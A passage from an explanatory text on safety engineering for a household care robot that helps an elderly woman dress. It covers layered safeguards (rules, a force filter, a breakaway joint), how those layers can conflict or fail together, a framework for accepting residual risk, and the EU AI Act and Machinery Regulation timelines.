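2. **The rules forbid or redirect.** The robot may continue only if she is sitting, has not said stop, and the cardigan is on the nurse's list of approved clothes, because wool gives her a rash. If any condition fails, the robot lets go of the cloth and asks her what she would like. If the pull stays above 12 N for two seconds, it also gives up.
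3. **The filter limits the movement.** With a pull of 5 N, it cuts the speed from 0.25 to 0.1 m/s.
4. **The hardware sets a ceiling.** The magnetic joint in the gripper parts at 20 N, with no software involved.

Each layer catches problems the others miss. Suppose the daughter sends a new woollen cardigan. The policy draws it on smoothly, the pull never exceeds 6 N and the joint holds, so only the nurse's list protects the woman's skin. If the cuff snags on her thumb instead, the list doesn't help, and the filter and the joint have to protect her.

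The list of approved clothes also partly solves the problem of listing hazards, because there are far fewer approved clothes than dangerous ones. But the robot will refuse a harmless new cardigan until the nurse has looked at it. Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, argue that a household robot should keep to its safety requirements in unfamiliar situations even when it cannot finish the task. The robot therefore needs a safe way to stop at every stage of putting on a cardigan, including when a sleeve is half on.

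### When layers conflict or fail together

Sinha and colleagues point out that mismatches between layers can produce dangerous behaviour that neither layer would produce alone. For example, suppose a rule makes the gripper freeze when the woman says "stop", while the filter makes it follow her arm as she draws it back. If the rule overrides the filter and the pull is already 5 N, moving her arm back just one centimetre raises the pull to 15 N. The designer should define stopping as no longer pulling, and give the filter priority over any rule about position.

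The policy and the filter can also deadlock. The policy commands another pull ten times a second, the filter blocks each one, and the woman sits with her stiff shoulder raised until somebody notices. The rules above include a time limit for this reason.

A model that interprets a scene is also slower than a filter that reads a force. The judge that Chen and colleagues used checked the scene about every 20 steps. At ten steps a second and 0.13 m/s, the gripper would move 26 cm between checks, nearly half the length of the sleeve. *HomeSafe-Bench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a two-level guard to ease this trade-off between speed and accuracy. With or without such a guard, protection against anything that can hurt her within a second or two should not depend on a slow judge.

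Layers fail together when they share a part. If the force sensor sticks at zero, the policy detects no resistance, the two-second rule never applies, and the filter calculates that the full 15 N is still available. Suppose each of these three misses a caught cuff once in 100 times. If their failures were independent, all three would miss it once in a million times. But if the shared sensor is stuck once in 10,000 times, that alone makes them fail together a hundred times as often. The magnetic joint adds more protection here than a fourth piece of software would, because it needs no sensor.

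A policy and a judge built from similar vision-language models may overlook the same hazard even if they share no parts, and adding a third such model would not help much. The nurse's list is a better check because it comes from somebody who knows the woman. Hardware also limits what any layer can detect. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a robot with no sense of smell, which cannot tell that milk has gone off.

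### Deciding that what remains is acceptable

Some dressings will still go wrong. The risk that remains after all protective measures is the *residual risk*, and somebody has to decide whether to accept it. *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) proposes conditions for accepting it. The paper is about robots that keep learning after they leave the factory, but the conditions also suit a robot whose maker sends it a new policy every few months.

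They start from the premise that nobody can fully align a robot with human values. Whoever chooses the values may not represent everyone. A short list of values is vague, and lengthening it introduces conflicts. Values also change, and software may not capture all their exceptions. The woman's page of values has each of these problems.

From this they argue against simply maximising alignment, which assumes that a robot becomes more acceptable as its behaviour gets closer to people's values. A very closely aligned robot may still do something unacceptable. In an invented example, robot A does what the nurse would have done on 99 evenings out of 100, but about once a year it mistakenly gives a second diabetes tablet. Robot B matches her on only 95 evenings, but its mistakes are all unnecessary phone calls. Most nurses would choose robot B, even though it matches the nurse less often.

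van Lier and colleagues hold that residual risk is acceptable only if it meets three conditions:

- *Limited.* There are credible limits to the harm. Likelihood and severity count, and so do the vulnerability of the people exposed, whether the harm is reversible, and whether small harms add up. A red mark once a month may pass. A skin tear that takes weeks to heal may not, even if it is rarer.
- *Justified.* The people who impose the risk can defend it publicly, including who bears it, who had the power to accept it and who can get redress. If the woman bears the risk while the care provider saves the money, her signature does not settle the matter, particularly if her only alternative is no help.
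- *Modifiable.* People can revise the judgement. For the cardigan, the nurse might review it every three months, after any injury, and whenever the woman's skin or memory gets worse.

They would also introduce robots gradually. Developers first test the machine and remove features that raise false expectations, such as eyes that cannot see. Experts on the place of use then decide whether the risk there is acceptable, unacceptable, or acceptable once reduced, for example by changing the room. The robot then works in an organisation where several people oversee it, and only later in private homes.

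A defender of maximising can fairly reply that the argument doesn't show more alignment is ever bad, and that the framework already requires alignment "as far as reasonably possible" at every stage. Designers could use the threshold and procedure it adds while still aligning the robot as closely as they can. The example of the two robots can also be read as showing a fault in the score. If a double dose counted a thousand times as much as a needless call, maximising would choose robot B. But changing the weights works only for mistakes that somebody has thought to weight.

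The order in which robots are introduced is also open to question. If the first organisation is a care home, its residents carry the early risk, and they are often frailer than people who still live at home. This is hard to reconcile with the demand for a fair distribution. What the robot learns there may also not transfer to other places, since Landuyt found that people from different institutions wanted different behaviour from the same robot.

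The third condition is weaker in elder care. A promise to review a judgement does not make up for a risk that nobody has limited, because an injury such as a broken hip at 82 often cannot be undone. Van Lier and colleagues acknowledge that they have not settled who would oversee the stages or what laws would enforce them, and until somebody does, the maker may end up judging the risks of its own robot.

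### What EU law will require

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, already requires this kind of judgement for high-risk systems. Under Article 9(5), providers must judge that the remaining risk is acceptable, both for each hazard and overall. Van Lier and colleagues note that the Act does not fully specify how to do this. Whether this requirement applies directly to a care robot depends on how the law classifies the robot.

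A household robot with an arm would normally count as a machine. The Machinery Regulation, which replaces an older directive on machine safety, applies from 20 January 2027, according to EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety at work. Such a robot could also have faced the AI Act's high-risk duties until 27 July 2026, when an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus came into force. The AI Act's technical duties for high-risk systems no longer apply directly to machinery, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*.

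The duties are meant to return through the Machinery Regulation. Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy (2026) notes that the European Commission may add AI safety requirements to that regulation, and that these must reflect the AI Act's main obligations. Intertek's *The EU Omnibus Carve-Out*, from a testing company, stresses that the January date has not moved. A team could therefore have to meet the general requirements in January and the AI requirements later. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* criticises the change because workers may be hurt when AI in a machine fails. The same concern applies to a woman being dressed by a care robot.

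The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the Machinery Regulation, lists the products that an outside body must assess. They include safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety. A force filter that keeps adjusting itself to the woman would probably fall into this category, while a magnetic joint or a filter with a fixed formula would not. A lawyer would have to judge whether a network that stops learning before sale counts as self-evolving. Either way, the designer has a legal as well as a technical reason to keep learning out of the parts that protect her.

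DIGITALEUROPE, an industry association that wanted robots that count as medical devices exempted too, complains in *AI omnibus* (2026) that they remain under both medical device law and the AI Act. This could change, since *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, mentions a new power for the Commission to limit the AI Act where other product laws already cover the same ground.

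The table's dates for high-risk systems come from *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, and the transparency date comes from ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*.

| Date | What applies | Which care robots it affects |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | AI Act duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI | Those that talk with people |
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation | Those sold as machines |
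| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | Few, unless the software also helps decide, for example, who gets an essential service |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act duties for high-risk AI inside certain regulated products | Those that count as medical devices |

The transparency duty is already in force, but it is hard to meet in dementia care. A notice at delivery does little for a woman who has forgotten it by evening. If she starts calling the robot by her late husband's name, the designer needs a rule for how the robot should answer, and her family and nurse should agree on the wording.
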